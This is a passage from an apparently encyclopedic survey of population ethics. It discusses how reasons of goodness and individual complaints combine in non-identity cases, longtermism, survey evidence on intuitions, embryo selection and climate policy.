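| 0.2 | 4 | 150 |

People who agree about the original case could still disagree about whether seventy-five years would be enough for Ann or she would need twice that. How much goodness we should give up to prevent each lost year may also depend on how many years would be lost. Losing a day may be too trivial to justify giving up any goodness to prevent it, and losing twenty years may matter more than twenty times as much as losing one.

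### Priority, sums and caps

In a 2025 article in *Utilitas*, Harney examines how the two kinds of reason might combine, a question he thinks earlier pluralists such as Temkin and McMahan left open. On his account, one kind of reason comes from how well off each person is, and the other from how much each person gains or loses compared with another available outcome. If we add up everyone's welfare levels, the first kind amounts to total welfare. Losses correspond to complaints, but Harney begins by also counting gains as reasons in favour of an outcome.

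When both kinds of reason favour the same option, we should choose it. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't help us decide the case of the twins.

We could give one kind of reason strict priority, so that the other only breaks ties. If goodness had priority, we would have to choose d1 even if Ann would live only a day past seventy. If gains and losses had priority, we would have to let any number of miserable people come into existence rather than impose a trivial loss on someone who exists either way. Harney rejects both kinds of priority and concludes that strengthening either kind of reason for an outcome should always strengthen our overall reason for it.

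A sum meets this condition. Harney compares it to putting weights on a scale, where each consideration adds something to its side. We can also multiply one kind of reason by a fixed amount, as k does. His objection is that gains and losses become negligible when most of the people affected exist in only one of the outcomes. These two policies illustrate the problem:

| | 1,000 existing people | 1 million future people |
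|---|---|---|
| First policy | 40 each | 51 each |
| Second policy | 50 each | 50 each (different people) |

The existing people have complaints against the first policy that add up to 10,000, but its total welfare is higher by 990,000. We should therefore choose the second policy only if k is above 99. With a billion future people instead of a million, k would have to be almost 100,000.

This objection to sums isn't decisive. Each complaint has the same weight as before, and it is not obvious that a loss of ten points should matter more because our choice affects fewer other people. The example may trouble us instead because many differences of one point per person can together outweigh much larger individual losses. If so, we are objecting to adding up small differences, as in Scanlon's case of the football viewers.

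Harney thinks we can avoid the objection with Temkin's idea of capping how much each kind of reason can contribute. For example, total welfare and losses might each contribute at most 1,000 points. If the contributions stopped growing once they reached 1,000, any further improvement would count for nothing, so Harney suggests they approach the cap without reaching it.

Suppose a total of T contributes 1,000 × T/(T + 1,000) points, which caps the contribution at 1,000. A total of 1,000 then contributes 500 points, and a total of a billion contributes 999.999. Doubling that billion adds only 0.0005 points. If losses follow the same formula, a single complaint of 1 takes away about one point, so it would be wrong to double the welfare in the world if this made one person slightly worse off. A higher cap would avoid this result only until the population became larger still. Harney admits that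 changes become relatively unimportant near a cap, but he still finds caps more suitable than the other ways of combining the totals.

One attraction of caps for Rüger is that if total welfare can contribute only so much, no number of marginally happy lives need outweigh a complaint like Zeke's. But the contribution of an additional life would then depend on how much welfare there already was, even among people our choice doesn't affect.

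### Adding across people or within each person

We can combine the two kinds of reason at different stages. On what Harney calls the Collective Approach, we add up everyone's levels, separately add up everyone's gains and losses, and then combine the two totals. On the Individual Approach, we combine each person's level with that person's gain or loss, and then add up the results across people. If we simply add the numbers, both approaches give the same answer, because the order of addition makes no difference. The order matters once we limit how much a gain or loss can contribute, and Harney uses two examples to argue that some limit is necessary.

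In both examples, we can calculate a score by adding each person's welfare level to their gain, or subtracting their loss, compared with the other outcome in which they exist. One example concerns a bad life:

| | Ali | Bel | Gain or loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Ω | none | 10 |
| B | Ω | −1,000 | −990 | −1,990 |
| C | Ω | −10 | +990 | 980 |

C has the highest score because Bel is 990 points better off in C than in B. By this scoring, we ought to create Bel with a life worth not living (C) rather than Ali with a good life (A), merely because we could have made Bel's life even worse (B). Harney finds this conclusion absurd. The conclusion depends on the set-wise reading, on which Bel's gain over B also counts in favour of C when we compare C with A.

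The other example concerns a good life:

| | Ali | Bel | Gain or loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Ω | −990 | −980 |
| B | 1,000 | Ω | +990 | 1,990 |
| C | Ω | −10 | none | −10 |

Here the theory correctly favours B. But it gives A a lower score than C, which implies that if we weren't going to choose B, we would have more reason to create Bel with a bad life than Ali with a good one.

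These results don't depend on giving the two kinds of reason equal weight. If we count gains and losses at only a hundredth of their size, C's score in the bad-life example falls to about 0, and A scores highest. But C scores highest again if we lower Bel's level in B to −3,000. Giving more weight to gains and losses when people are badly off doesn't avoid these results either, because it would make Ali's loss less important but Bel's gain more important.

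We could cap how much gains and losses contribute. But only one person gains in the bad-life example, so the cap would have to be below 20 points to stop C from winning. The combined losses of a thousand people in Beth's position would then also count for less than 20 points.

### A limit for each person

Harney next considers limiting the effect of each person's gain or loss, so that it can strengthen or weaken the reason that comes from that person's welfare level but never reverse it. Ali's good life remains a reason in favour of A no matter how much better it could have been, and Bel's bad life remains a reason against C no matter how much worse it could have been. We then have more reason to choose A than C in both examples. Only the Individual Approach allows this limit, because by the time we combine the totals on the Collective Approach, we no longer know whose gain or loss we are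 counting.

The limit has to work gradually, because if Ali's loss counted in full until it cancelled the value of his life, any further loss would make no difference. One gradual rule is to multiply the level of a good life by its ratio to the best level the person could have had. If Ali's life is at 10 but could have been at 1,000, it would count as 10 × 10/1,000, or 0.1. If it could have been at 2,000, it would count as 0.05.

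A rule like this can still support d2 for the twins. Beth's fifty years in d1 would count as 50 × 50/70, or about 36. Adding Ann's 71 years gives d1 a score of about 107, while d2 scores at least 120.

Harney has two objections to the proposal. One is that it makes our reasons far too sensitive to small changes around zero. Suppose that Ali could be at 1,000 in B, and consider three levels he might have in A:

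| Ali's level in A | Ali's loss | What Ali contributes to A's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 or −1,000 |
| −1 | 1,001 | −1,002 |

At 1, Ali's life must remain a reason in favour of A, so his loss can't take the weight of that reason below zero. At −1, his life is already a reason against A, and his loss adds its full weight to that reason. The proposal doesn't settle what happens at 0, where there is no reason to strengthen or weaken. If the loss doesn't count there, the weight jumps by about 1,000 points between 0 and −1, and it makes no difference that someone at 0 could have had a wonderful life. If the loss counts in full, the jump is between 0 and 1. We could remove the jump by giving losses less weight the closer a bad life is to 0, but then it would hardly matter that we had left Ali at −1 when he could have been at 1,000.

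Harney's other objection concerns people who are unequally well off. Suppose one option would lower Ali's wellbeing from 40 to 30 and Bel's from 20 to 10. Many people think Bel's loss matters more because Bel is worse off. But on the rule above, the loss takes 7.5 points from the value of Ali's life and only 5 from the value of Bel's. Harney argues that any plausible rule that approaches the limit gradually will have this result, because a life closer to zero has less value to lose.

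### Counting losses but not gains

Harney eventually abandons the limit and counts losses but not gains. In the bad-life example, the 990 points between B and C then count against B but no longer count in favour of C. A scores 10 and C scores −10, so we should create Ali.

Every gain in one outcome is a loss in another, so ignoring gains is less arbitrary than it may seem. Bel's gain in C compared with B is the same fact as her loss in B compared with C. If we count the loss against B, we have already taken account of what is at stake for her. This change brings Harney's view close to Rüger's, on which people have complaints about losses but their gains provide no separate reason.

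The good-life example is still a problem. Ali's loss gives A a score of −980 and Bel's bad life gives C a score of only −10, so C ranks above A. Harney is inclined to accept this ranking. We ought to choose B, so the ranking of A and C matters only if we are going to do something wrong anyway. In that case, he thinks, avoiding Ali's enormous loss could justify creating a slightly bad life.

This defence is less convincing when there is a strong reason against B:

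| | Ali | Bel | Cam | Score, counting only losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Ω | Ω | −980 |
| B | 1,000 | Ω | −5,000 | −4,000 |
| C | Ω | −10 | Ω | −10 |

C now has the highest score, so we are obliged to create Bel with a bad life rather than Ali with a good one. Harney accepts that a large enough loss can sometimes make such a choice obligatory, though he finds this surprising.

Rüger could use Scanlon's test to avoid this verdict. We could give Ali more only by giving Cam a terrible life, so Ali can't reasonably object to A. But this reply fails if nobody would suffer in B. Suppose we replace Cam with Dan, who would be at 2,000 in A and C but would not exist in B. Nobody could object to B, so Ali's complaint against A would stand. The scores would be 1,020 for A, 1,000 for B and 1,990 for C, and we would again have to create Bel instead of Ali. Pluralists therefore still need some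 restriction on what a complaint can justify when there are three or more options. Harney (2027) treats choices between two outcomes and choices among several in separate chapters of *The Dual Force of Welfare*.

### When the future is very large

These examples all involve a handful of people, but Rüger points out that human history has probably only just begun, so almost all the good that humanity could achieve lies in the far future. Goodness might then determine nearly every choice, even if it were a tiny part of a moral theory. He admits that his own theory might be "toothless in practice". Because he usually measures goodness by total welfare, the theory would often require us to act as utilitarians would. He doesn't see this as an objection to the theory's structure, since two kinds of reason can both matter even if one almost always outweighs the other.

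Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, reports an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that we should expect at least 100 trillion future people. Suppose that a policy has a one-in-a-billion chance of raising the welfare of that many people by one point each. If we multiply the benefit by its probability, as is usual, the policy is worth 100,000 points. Beth's complaint of 20 would outweigh it only if k were above 5,000.

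Complaints don't grow with the size of the future in the same way. Any policy that affects people centuries from now will also affect who is born, so most of those people could not have been better off. Most complaints will therefore come from people who are alive now or will be born soon.

Rüger compares the problem to the duty not to lie. Almost nobody thinks this duty would still hold if the universe would end unless someone broke it. If complaints aren't absolute either, a large enough future should outweigh them too. Caps would prevent this, but only by making the welfare of trillions of people count for very little.

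Rüger has proposed another way to limit the weight of goodness in choices that don't affect who exists. On this view, we should satisfy one person's claim to our help if it is much stronger than any competing claim, and otherwise bring about the best outcome. This proposal is difficult to extend to the twins, because if we choose d2, Ann never exists and so has no claim that could compete with Beth's. We would then have to choose d2 no matter how long Ann could have lived, as we would if only complaints counted.

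### Good lives as reasons that never require

Greaves and MacAskill, who defend longtermism, argue that in many choices the best option is the one with the best prospects for the far future. They add that when enough value is at stake, other moral considerations tend to become insignificant, so we ought to do what is best. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen accepts the first claim but rejects the second, which he calls the Stakes Principle.

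His counterexample is Scanlon's case of the man receiving electric shocks in the transmitter room. If watching football is good, we can make the broadcast as valuable as we like by adding viewers. Yet many people believe we ought to rescue the man however many viewers there are.

Mogensen argues that if "better than" is transitive, leaving the man where he is produces the better outcome when the audience is large enough. It would be better to spare many people pain only slightly less intense than the man's than to spare him, and better still to spare many more people slightly milder pain. Repeating this step eventually leads to people who merely miss some football. This answers the objection that rescuing the man always produces the better outcome and that goodness therefore doesn't conflict with what we ought to do.

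Mogensen denies that we could argue in the same way that we *ought* to leave him there, because he thinks that what we ought to choose between pairs of options need not be transitive. He uses an example that Frick developed from the work of Frances Kamm. We ought to turn a runaway train away from five people, even though it will kill one person on another track. We ought to let it kill the five rather than stop it by pushing someone into its path, even if that person would survive with injuries that left their life barely worth living. But suppose the person we could push is the same one who would die if we turned the train. Then it is not true that we ought to turn the train rather than push this person, since pushing would be better for them and worse for nobody.

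The transmitter room example shows at most that the Stakes Principle has exceptions. Mogensen doesn't think it settles what we owe to the future, because the benefits to future people need not be trivial. His main argument concerns the non-identity problem.

In Mogensen's example, Hiroko has an infection that will make her child blind if she conceives now. If she waits a year, she will have a different child who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers a person's welfare and invites readers who disagree to substitute another condition. He grants that waiting would be better, but denies that Hiroko has to wait. If her only alternative were to have no child, she could permissibly have the blind child. If she could have either a sighted child or no child, she could permissibly have no child. He then asks why it would be wrong for her to have the blind child when she could have the sighted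 one.

Permissibility isn't always transitive either. You may miss lunch with a friend to save someone's life at great risk to yourself. You may also play video games instead of taking that risk. But it would be wrong to miss the lunch to play video games. Mogensen thinks exceptions like this need an explanation, and he finds no good explanation in Hiroko's case.

Rüger could say that raising a child is demanding, which gives Hiroko a reason not to have any child but no reason to have the blind child instead of the sighted one. Mogensen would reply that Hiroko is still permitted to have no child even if her life will go equally well whether or not she becomes a mother. Rüger has to disagree, just as he has to say that you must press the button that creates Eve.

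Mogensen then argues that even a large difference in goodness doesn't create an obligation. If Hiroko may conceive without waiting once, he thinks she may presumably do so each time she faces the choice, and may decide in advance to do so every time. If the choice is repeated often enough, the difference in goodness can be as large as we like. An opponent could question the step from one choice to many. You may be free to decline one request for a small donation, but it doesn't follow that you may resolve to decline every such request for the rest of your life.

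We may feel Hiroko should wait partly because blindness is a disability. Few people think parents must delay having a child with normal senses to have one with extraordinary senses. Mogensen expects people in the far future to be richer and healthier than we are, so raising their average welfare will usually mean replacing people who would have had good lives with people who will have even better ones. The intuition that we must choose the better-off people is weakest in cases like these.

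Mogensen suggests, much as Pummer does, that a good life can justify creating a person but never requires it. This would explain why Hiroko may do less than the best. On Mogensen's version, the good lives of some people can justify creating others whose lives will be bad, which is why we may let humanity continue even though some future lives will be full of suffering.

If Mogensen is right, we are not obliged to disregard anyone's complaint for the sake of creating happier people, however large the future is, though we may still be permitted to. If Ann could live for a million years, the value of her life would justify choosing d1, but we could also choose d2 for Beth's sake. The problem for pluralists is that Clare would no longer have to wait, and we would no longer be obliged to choose the better outcome in the non-identity case. That obligation was one of their two grounds for pluralism.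 To keep it without making the far future decisive in every choice, they need to explain why the goodness of an outcome can oblige us to act when a single child is at stake but not when trillions of people are.

### If people far in the future could complain

Complaints would matter more if people far in the future had them too. In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Floris (2026) argues that distant future people already have a moral status as "expected persons", and so have at least some rights now. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran supposes for the sake of argument that they have the same sort of complaints as people alive today, and that our choices won't affect how many people exist. Even then, she argues, their complaints would usually be too weak to compete with those of people we can help now.

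Curran describes 100 million people who each have a 0.005% risk of developing a fatal disease. We can either remove the risk for all of them or cure Arthur, who already has the disease and will almost certainly die without treatment. Preventing the disease would save 5,000 lives on average. But if we compare complaints one at a time, as Scanlon does, nobody in the large group has a complaint nearly as strong as Arthur's.

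We might instead consider the people who will actually die. If each person's risk is independent of the others', about 5,000 people will develop the disease, and their deaths could justify prevention. Curran thinks this reply fails for many of the dangers that concern longtermists, because the risks are linked. An asteroid may kill everyone if it strikes, but it will kill nobody if it misses, so there is no group of 5,000 people whom we can expect to save. Each of the 100 million possible victims has a complaint of death, which we have to discount by 99.995% because prevention lowers their chance of dying by only 0.005 percentage points.

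Curran reaches a similar conclusion about theories that allow complaints to add up when they are similar enough in strength. On such a theory, the complaints of ten people who would become quadriplegic might together outweigh the complaint of one person who would die. But a complaint about a tiny chance of death is too weak to count against a complaint about nearly certain death, however many people face the tiny chance.

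This reasoning has an awkward consequence for public safety. Suppose there is a 0.05% chance that a volcano will erupt and kill all 10 million people in a city. A government can either protect them or pay for the treatment that would save one patient, Donald. It seems obvious that the government should protect the city, but each inhabitant's complaint is far weaker than Donald's.

Curran suggests assessing disaster prevention programmes as a whole. One project may be unlikely to save anyone, but a government that protects many places against many disasters can expect to save lives eventually. We can also assess a single project over a longer period, since the chance that the volcano will erupt increases with time. This doesn't work as well for catastrophes in the far future. Our chance of helping is small in those cases because we have little power over what happens then, and looking further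 ahead doesn't give us more.

Curran acknowledges that these replies have limits. A programme with a 70% chance of saving many lives seems well worth having. But a complaint of death discounted by 30% is still weaker than the complaint of someone who will certainly die, so the programme is still hard to justify unless we let some complaints add up.

Pluralists can't use Curran's argument to protect present people from the demands of helping future people unless they limit how much weight they give to making the world better. Arthur has the strongest complaint, but the prevention programme has the much better expected outcome. If pluralists add up complaints across people, as Harney's theory allows, the large group's small complaints together outweigh Arthur's, and both reasons favour the prevention programme. If they compare complaints one at a time, they should help Arthur only if his complaint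 outweighs the expected value of saving 5,000 lives. Protecting the city from the volcano would also save 5,000 lives on average. So unless Curran's replies succeed, a pluralist who gives Arthur's complaint that much weight should save Donald and leave the city unprotected.

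## What people judge and what follows for policy

Many of the arguments so far depend on judgements about cases. Parfit relied on the judgement that his two medical programmes are equally worthwhile, and McMahan on the judgement that we have more reason to help someone than to create a longer-lived person instead of someone else. Philosophers mostly test such judgements on themselves, their colleagues and their students, who may not be typical. *Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem* (2017), which reports an early survey on the subject, suggests asking other people too, because philosophers may need to re-examine their reasoning if their conclusions differ greatly from what the public thinks.

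### Surveys and experiments

Doolabh, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 763 readers of the online magazine *Aeon* in a larger follow-up, *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?* (2019). Half had a graduate degree, and a fifth had already read about the non-identity problem. The main question concerned the Zika virus, which can cause severe brain damage in a fetus if a woman catches it during pregnancy. Mosquito repellent would protect children who were going to exist anyway. Contraception would let women delay pregnancy until the danger had fallen, which would mean having different children.

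Of the participants, 52% chose repellent, 37% chose contraception, and 11% had no preference. Their reasons suggest that the preference for repellent is not evidence of support for giving weight to complaints. Many who preferred repellent said contraception would restrict women's reproductive freedom. After the researchers explained the non-identity problem, the average answer moved only from 4.26 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale, where 7 meant a strong preference for repellent. Only 135 people mentioned non-identity when explaining their answers, and 116 of them said it had made no difference.

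The researchers also asked how many more cases the other programme would have to prevent before people switched to it. After the explanation, 46% said they would switch for a hundred more cases or fewer, while about a third said they would never switch. This resembles asking how much goodness a complaint can outweigh. But someone who would never choose contraception may have a moral objection to it, so we can't use the answers to estimate k.

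Participants also rated claims about Parfit's case of Depletion on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). The average was 2.53 for the claim that choosing Depletion would be wrong, 2.37 for the claim that it would be harmful, and 2.11 for the claim that future generations could blame us. People agreed with Parfit that Depletion is wrong, but agreed even more strongly that it harms later people, which he denied. Perhaps they forgot that these people would not otherwise have existed, or perhaps they think we can harm people by causing them to be badly off even if they could not have been better off. Only the first explanation would give some support to Boonin, who thinks our reaction to such cases comes from habit.

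In *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem?*, Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota (2025) gave each of 823 Americans a real dollar to share with a stranger, under three sets of rules. The ordinary version had one possible recipient. Another had eleven, each matched to a different amount from nothing to a dollar, so the amount given also determined who received it. Someone who received ten cents could not have received more. The third version also had eleven possible recipients, but the computer picked one at random.

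In an earlier experiment by Kopec and Bruner, people gave about 23% of the money in the ordinary game but only 16% when the amount they gave determined who received it. Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota did not find that people were more selfish in that version. Fewer participants shared the dollar equally in either of the games with eleven possible recipients, which suggests that the size of the group may matter more than the effect on who receives the money. Nasgowitz and Soto-Mota interpret their results as evidence that the No-Difference View is widespread.

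Unlike in a non-identity case, all eleven possible recipients in the game exist. If I give ten cents, the person matched to eighty cents gets nothing and could have had eighty, so they have a complaint even if they never learn of it. We may therefore learn more from the experiment about how people treat strangers who will never find out what they could have had than about how they regard people who might never exist.

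*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. People judged it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, contrary to the neutrality intuition. The paper also describes a study by the economist Dean Spears about a couple considering another child. Nearly 75% of participants thought that both the child's possible happiness and its possible suffering were morally relevant to the decision, while 15% thought only its possible suffering was relevant.

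These answers support Rüger's claim that a good life makes an outcome better, but they don't show that we ought to create Eve. Even Pummer can agree that a child's happiness is relevant to the couple's decision, since he thinks it helps make having the child permissible.

Many participants did give suffering extra weight, since they thought that a population needs more happy than unhappy people to be good overall. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that, in this research, people on average required about a hundred happy people for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. A few very high answers can raise an average considerably, but the figure fits Rüger's weaker asymmetry better than a theory that weighs happiness and suffering equally.

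Other answers show why we shouldn't treat popular judgements as proof. Participants preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average welfare. Judging populations by their average welfare supports the same choice, which most philosophers consider a decisive objection to that approach. When the researchers prompted participants to reflect, they more strongly preferred the population with the higher total welfare. Reinstein, summarising the project for The Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of research, calls it a strong start that needs further work. Such studies can correct a philosopher who says that everyone shares a judgement, but to learn whether the judgement is true, we still have to ask what explains it and what else it commits us to.

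### Treating patients or changing who is conceived

A health ministry may have to choose between helping patients and affecting which children people have. Suppose it can pay for gene therapy that gives each of 100 newborns with a genetic disorder ten more years of life. For the same money, it can pay for embryo selection, so that couples who carry the disorder have 200 children who will each live ten years longer than the children they would otherwise have had.

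| What counts | What the ministry should fund | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Only goodness | Embryo selection | It adds 2,000 years of life instead of 1,000 |
| Only complaints | Gene therapy | Without it, each newborn has a complaint of 10 years |
| Both | Gene therapy if k is above 1 | The complaints total 1,000 years, and so does the loss of goodness |

If a reason to create someone has half the weight of a reason to save someone, as Chappell tentatively suggests, then k is exactly 1 and the two programmes tie.

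The choice is less clear when none of the patients exists yet. Wilkinson (2024) considers a medicine that causes birth defects, like the epilepsy drug valproate, in *The Two-Tier Problem*. One programme would detect pregnancies early and switch the women to another medicine. The other would require women taking the medicine to use effective contraception, and would prevent twice as many cases. Wilkinson says that if we care only about making particular people better or worse off, we should choose early detection.

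That is correct if the two programmes serve different women, as Parfit's do. But if they serve the same women, most of the children whom early detection would have helped would never be conceived under the contraception programme, so they could not complain. Contraception would then be better and would leave few people with complaints. Whether the two kinds of reason conflict therefore depends on how the programmes work, not just on whether one of them helps particular people.

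Wilkinson also describes a case that should worry anyone who gives complaints great weight. A company learns that its medicine sometimes causes malformations in children whose mothers take it. Instead of making the medicine safer, the company adds a harmless ingredient that changes when women ovulate. The affected children are now different from those the women would have had without the medicine, so none of them could have been better off without it. This removes the children's complaints, but it is hard to see it as an improvement.

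### The Two-Tier Deontic View

Wilkinson's solution, the Two-Tier Deontic View, is that we have a stronger reason to benefit a particular person than to create a better-off one only if we have a special duty to that person. The strength of the reason depends on the strength of the duty. Without such a duty, the No-Difference View is correct.

Wilkinson supports this with a variation on Parfit's example of Jack. Jack is 60 and will die unless his doctor pays for treatment that gives him one more year. The money could instead let a couple have a child who will live to 80 rather than a different child who would live to 60. Many people think the doctor has a stronger reason to treat Jack. But if Jack has not yet been conceived, and we are deciding whether to develop a treatment he will need in sixty years, Wilkinson thinks we have much less reason to favour him, if any. The doctor's duty to an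 existing patient can explain this difference, but Jack's complaint alone can't, because he could complain in both cases.

This would also explain why McMahan found that benefits to particular people sometimes seem to matter only slightly more and sometimes vastly more. Wilkinson recommends that policymakers, who ought to be impartial among people not yet conceived, choose whichever programme prevents more birth defects. But he thinks they may have duties to babies who already exist, so they might have to fund the gene therapy even if embryo selection would prevent many more cases. He accepts that this would make the outcome worse.

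The view has the unusual implication that the right choice for the twins may depend on who makes it. You are going to be Beth's parent whatever you do, so you may have a duty to her that justifies choosing d2. But an official making the same choice for a family of strangers should choose d1. Otsuka and Rüger would reject this, since Beth loses twenty years in either case.

Wilkinson admits he can't refute people who think complaints matter even without special duties. Tony Hope and John McMillan, for example, think we have more reason to prevent 100 future people from being deaf than to ensure that 100 hearing people exist instead of 100 deaf people. Wilkinson himself raises a harder case for his view, in which a philanthropist with no connection to Jack decides how to spend the money. He thinks the philanthropist should pay for the longer-lived child. If we think Jack, who is alive and about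 to die, has a special claim even on a stranger, we need an explanation other than the doctor's role.

### Editing an embryo or selecting another

Some people think parents should prefer editing an embryo to selecting a different one, because only editing benefits the future child. Thomas Douglas and Katrien Devolder call this the Benefit Argument. Suppose a clinic has two embryos. One would become Mia, who has a genetic disorder that editing can correct, and the other would become Leo, who doesn't have the disorder.

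| | Mia | Leo | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant Mia's embryo unedited | 50 | Ω | Mia, 20 |
| Edit Mia's embryo | 70 | Ω | none |
| Implant Leo's embryo | Ω | 70 | none |

Editing and selection are equally good here, and nobody has a complaint against either. So on all three positions the parents may do either, but should not implant Mia's embryo unedited. Editing would benefit Mia, but if the parents choose Leo, she will never exist, so she cannot complain about missing that benefit. The Benefit Argument therefore requires more than complaints, such as a claim to be benefited or a parental duty to the embryo. Wilkinson thinks parents may have such a duty, depending on the embryo's moral status.

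Avoiding complaints can even count in favour of selection. If editing goes wrong and leaves Mia at 40, she can complain that she would have been at 50 without it. Choosing Leo carries no similar risk. Wilkinson also says that parents must give weight to the danger of harming their child, which may be a reason to prefer selection while the risks of editing remain uncertain.

Philosophers disagree about whether editing an embryo benefits anyone. A couple with only affected embryos will often try another cycle of fertility treatment rather than implant one of them. Douglas and Devolder argue that the edited child would then probably not have existed without editing, so editing does not make the child better off. Jeff McMahan and Julian Savulescu reply that we should compare editing the embryo with leaving it unedited. We can identify complaints without settling this dispute if we compare each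 outcome with every available option rather than with what would probably have happened.

Another difficulty is that a large enough genetic change might replace one possible person with another. Wilkinson points out that if changes to the brain do this, mistakes in them would matter less than mistakes elsewhere in the body, because the resulting child could not have existed without those changes. A doctor who wanted to avoid complaints would then have a reason to make larger changes, although most of us would expect the doctor to be more careful with them.

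In *Toombes v Mitchell* (2021), a British court found a doctor negligent for failing to advise a woman to take folate before conceiving, and allowed a claim by her child, who had spina bifida. With the right advice, the woman would have waited and had a different child, so the claimant would never have existed. Such a claim seems impossible if people can object only to being worse off. The decision fits Kumar's view that a person can be wronged without being worse off, although a court may have legal reasons for allowing a claim that don't settle the moral question.

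People who agree that one child would have a better life than another may still disagree about what to require of parents. Doolabh and colleagues asked what a clinic should do when a test could show which of a couple's two embryos would have a disability. On average across three disabilities, 41% said the clinic should tell the couple about the test, and 26% said it should run the test and advise against implanting an affected embryo. People were more willing to recommend selection when the disability was more severe.

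### Climate change

Like the economic policies Parfit discusses, climate policy will affect who exists a few generations from now. Otsuka concludes that distant future people would not have strong complaints against a collective failure to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. One person's emissions, however, typically don't change who most people in the next few generations will be. Broome estimates that the lifetime emissions of a typical person in a rich country shorten other people's lives by about four months in total, down from his earlier estimate of six. He thinks it "extraordinarily unlikely" that these emissions will leave nobody worse off.

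These claims lead to an odd division of responsibility. If a country has 60 million people and each causes the loss of four months of life, the total loss is 20 million years. Many of the people who lose those years may have a complaint against each individual emitter. But if they would never have existed under a different national policy, they have no complaint against the government for allowing all the emissions.

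If only goodness counts, this makes no difference, and both governments and individuals have reason to reduce emissions whenever the benefits exceed the costs. If only complaints count, the government's reasons come from people who are alive now or will exist anyway, and Otsuka points out that there are already billions of them. Pluralists can appeal both to these complaints and to the better lives later people would have.

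An individual's reasons depend on how we combine complaints. If four months of lost life were spread equally over a million people, each would lose about ten seconds. If we compare complaints one at a time, as Scanlon does, so small a loss could hardly require anyone to give up driving. Otsuka thinks the losses still matter when spread thinly, but to explain why they matter enough, we have to add them up or find that a few people face much larger losses.

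### When each act harms someone but all of them together do not

Tomlin (2022), in *The Impure Non-Identity Problem*, argues that climate change is one of many cases in which separate acts each make someone worse off, although the acts taken together make nobody worse off. He calls these impure non-identity cases. In one example, an official considers relaxing pollution rules for two factories. Each factory will then fire the person who monitors its pollution. Both of them will move house and have a different child from the one they would have had, beside the lake that the other factory pollutes. With some illustrative numbers, the possibilities are:

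| | Alice | Alan | Bella | Boris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factory fires its monitor | Ω | 70 | Ω | 70 |
| Only the first does | 70 | Ω | Ω | 70 |
| Only the second does | Ω | 70 | 70 | Ω |
| Both do | 50 | Ω | 50 | Ω |

Suppose both monitors lose their jobs. If the first factory had kept its monitor, Bella would have been at 70, so she has a complaint of 20 against that factory. Alice has the same complaint against the second. But neither girl would have existed if the official had kept the rules, so the official's decision made neither of them worse off.

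Tomlin then imagines that one company owns both factories. The owner can truly say that firing both monitors harms nobody, and also that each firing harms a child. If harms are harder to justify than replacing one person with another, the owner seems to get conflicting advice.

We can avoid this conflict by comparing the chosen outcome with every available one, as the definition of a complaint requires. The owner could have fired either monitor alone, and each girl would be at 70 in one of those outcomes, so both girls have a complaint against the owner. The same is true of the official if the official could have relaxed the rules for only one factory. If the official can only keep the rules or abolish them, nobody has a complaint against abolishing them, though the outcome is still worse.

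This answer is less helpful for climate policy. A government has many policies to choose from, but different policies lead to different people existing, so there may be none under which the same distant future people exist and are better off. The answer also makes complaints depend heavily on how much control someone has. In another of Tomlin's examples, a commander orders 2,000 soldiers to lay one landmine each, and years later each mine injures a child. Laying at least 1,000 mines causes local families to move away and have different children from those they would have had. Any one soldier could have spared a child by refusing, since the same children would still have existed. But if the commander's only alternative was to lay no mines, none of the injured children would have existed without the order.

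Suppose a harm counts twice as much as an equal loss that comes from replacing one person with another. Defending the country might then justify the commander's order without justifying what any soldier does. Tomlin also imagines that the commander could release all the mines by pressing a button, which would harm nobody because it is a single act. If the button also injured one more child, who would have existed anyway, pressing it would count as 2,002 units of loss, while the soldiers' acts would count as 4,000. The weighting therefore favors the button, but it is hard to believe that the commander should press it and injure 2,001 children instead of 2,000.

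Tomlin suggests that when people act under someone's authority, or when their acts achieve something only together, we might assess all the acts as one. The soldiers could then say that their acts, like the order, harm nobody. But this reverses the common view that it is less bad to let others cause harm than to cause it ourselves. A government could find it easier to justify ordering factories to pollute than merely allowing them to, because the pollution it ordered would count as its own act.

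The No-Difference View avoids these problems because on that view it doesn't matter whether we look at one act or many. Tomlin thinks the problems may lead us to accept the view, though he reports that some philosophers are not persuaded. They can point out that groups of acts cause puzzles even when our choices don't affect who exists. If several people stab Caesar at once and any one wound would kill him, none of them makes him worse off by joining in, but together they kill him.

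We can answer each of Caesar's attackers by pointing to what they did together. That answer fails in Tomlin's last example, where a country's emissions will eventually destroy a plant that its income depends on and cause a migration that changes who exists in the next generation. No single emitter makes a difference to either result. The emissions as a whole don't make the next generation worse off either, because those people would not have existed without the emissions.

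Tomlin thinks the people who come to exist after the migration may still have a complaint if the migration becomes unavoidable before the plant's destruction does. The country could then have stopped between those two points, and the same people would have lived better lives. If the destruction becomes unavoidable first, those people could never have been better off.

That reversed order raises another question for anyone who gives complaints weight. Suppose the plant is already doomed but the migration is still avoidable. If the country stops emitting now, the next generation will be badly off and can complain that it should have stopped sooner. If it continues, different people will exist who are just as badly off but have no complaint. Tomlin finds it counterintuitive that the country should continue in order to avoid complaints. A pluralist can agree by considering only the options that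 remain, which no longer include saving the plant. But the pluralist must then give up the reply to Thornley's lever case that complaints depend on all the options we had at the start. If that reply is right, the country has a reason to keep polluting until nobody is left who could have been better off.
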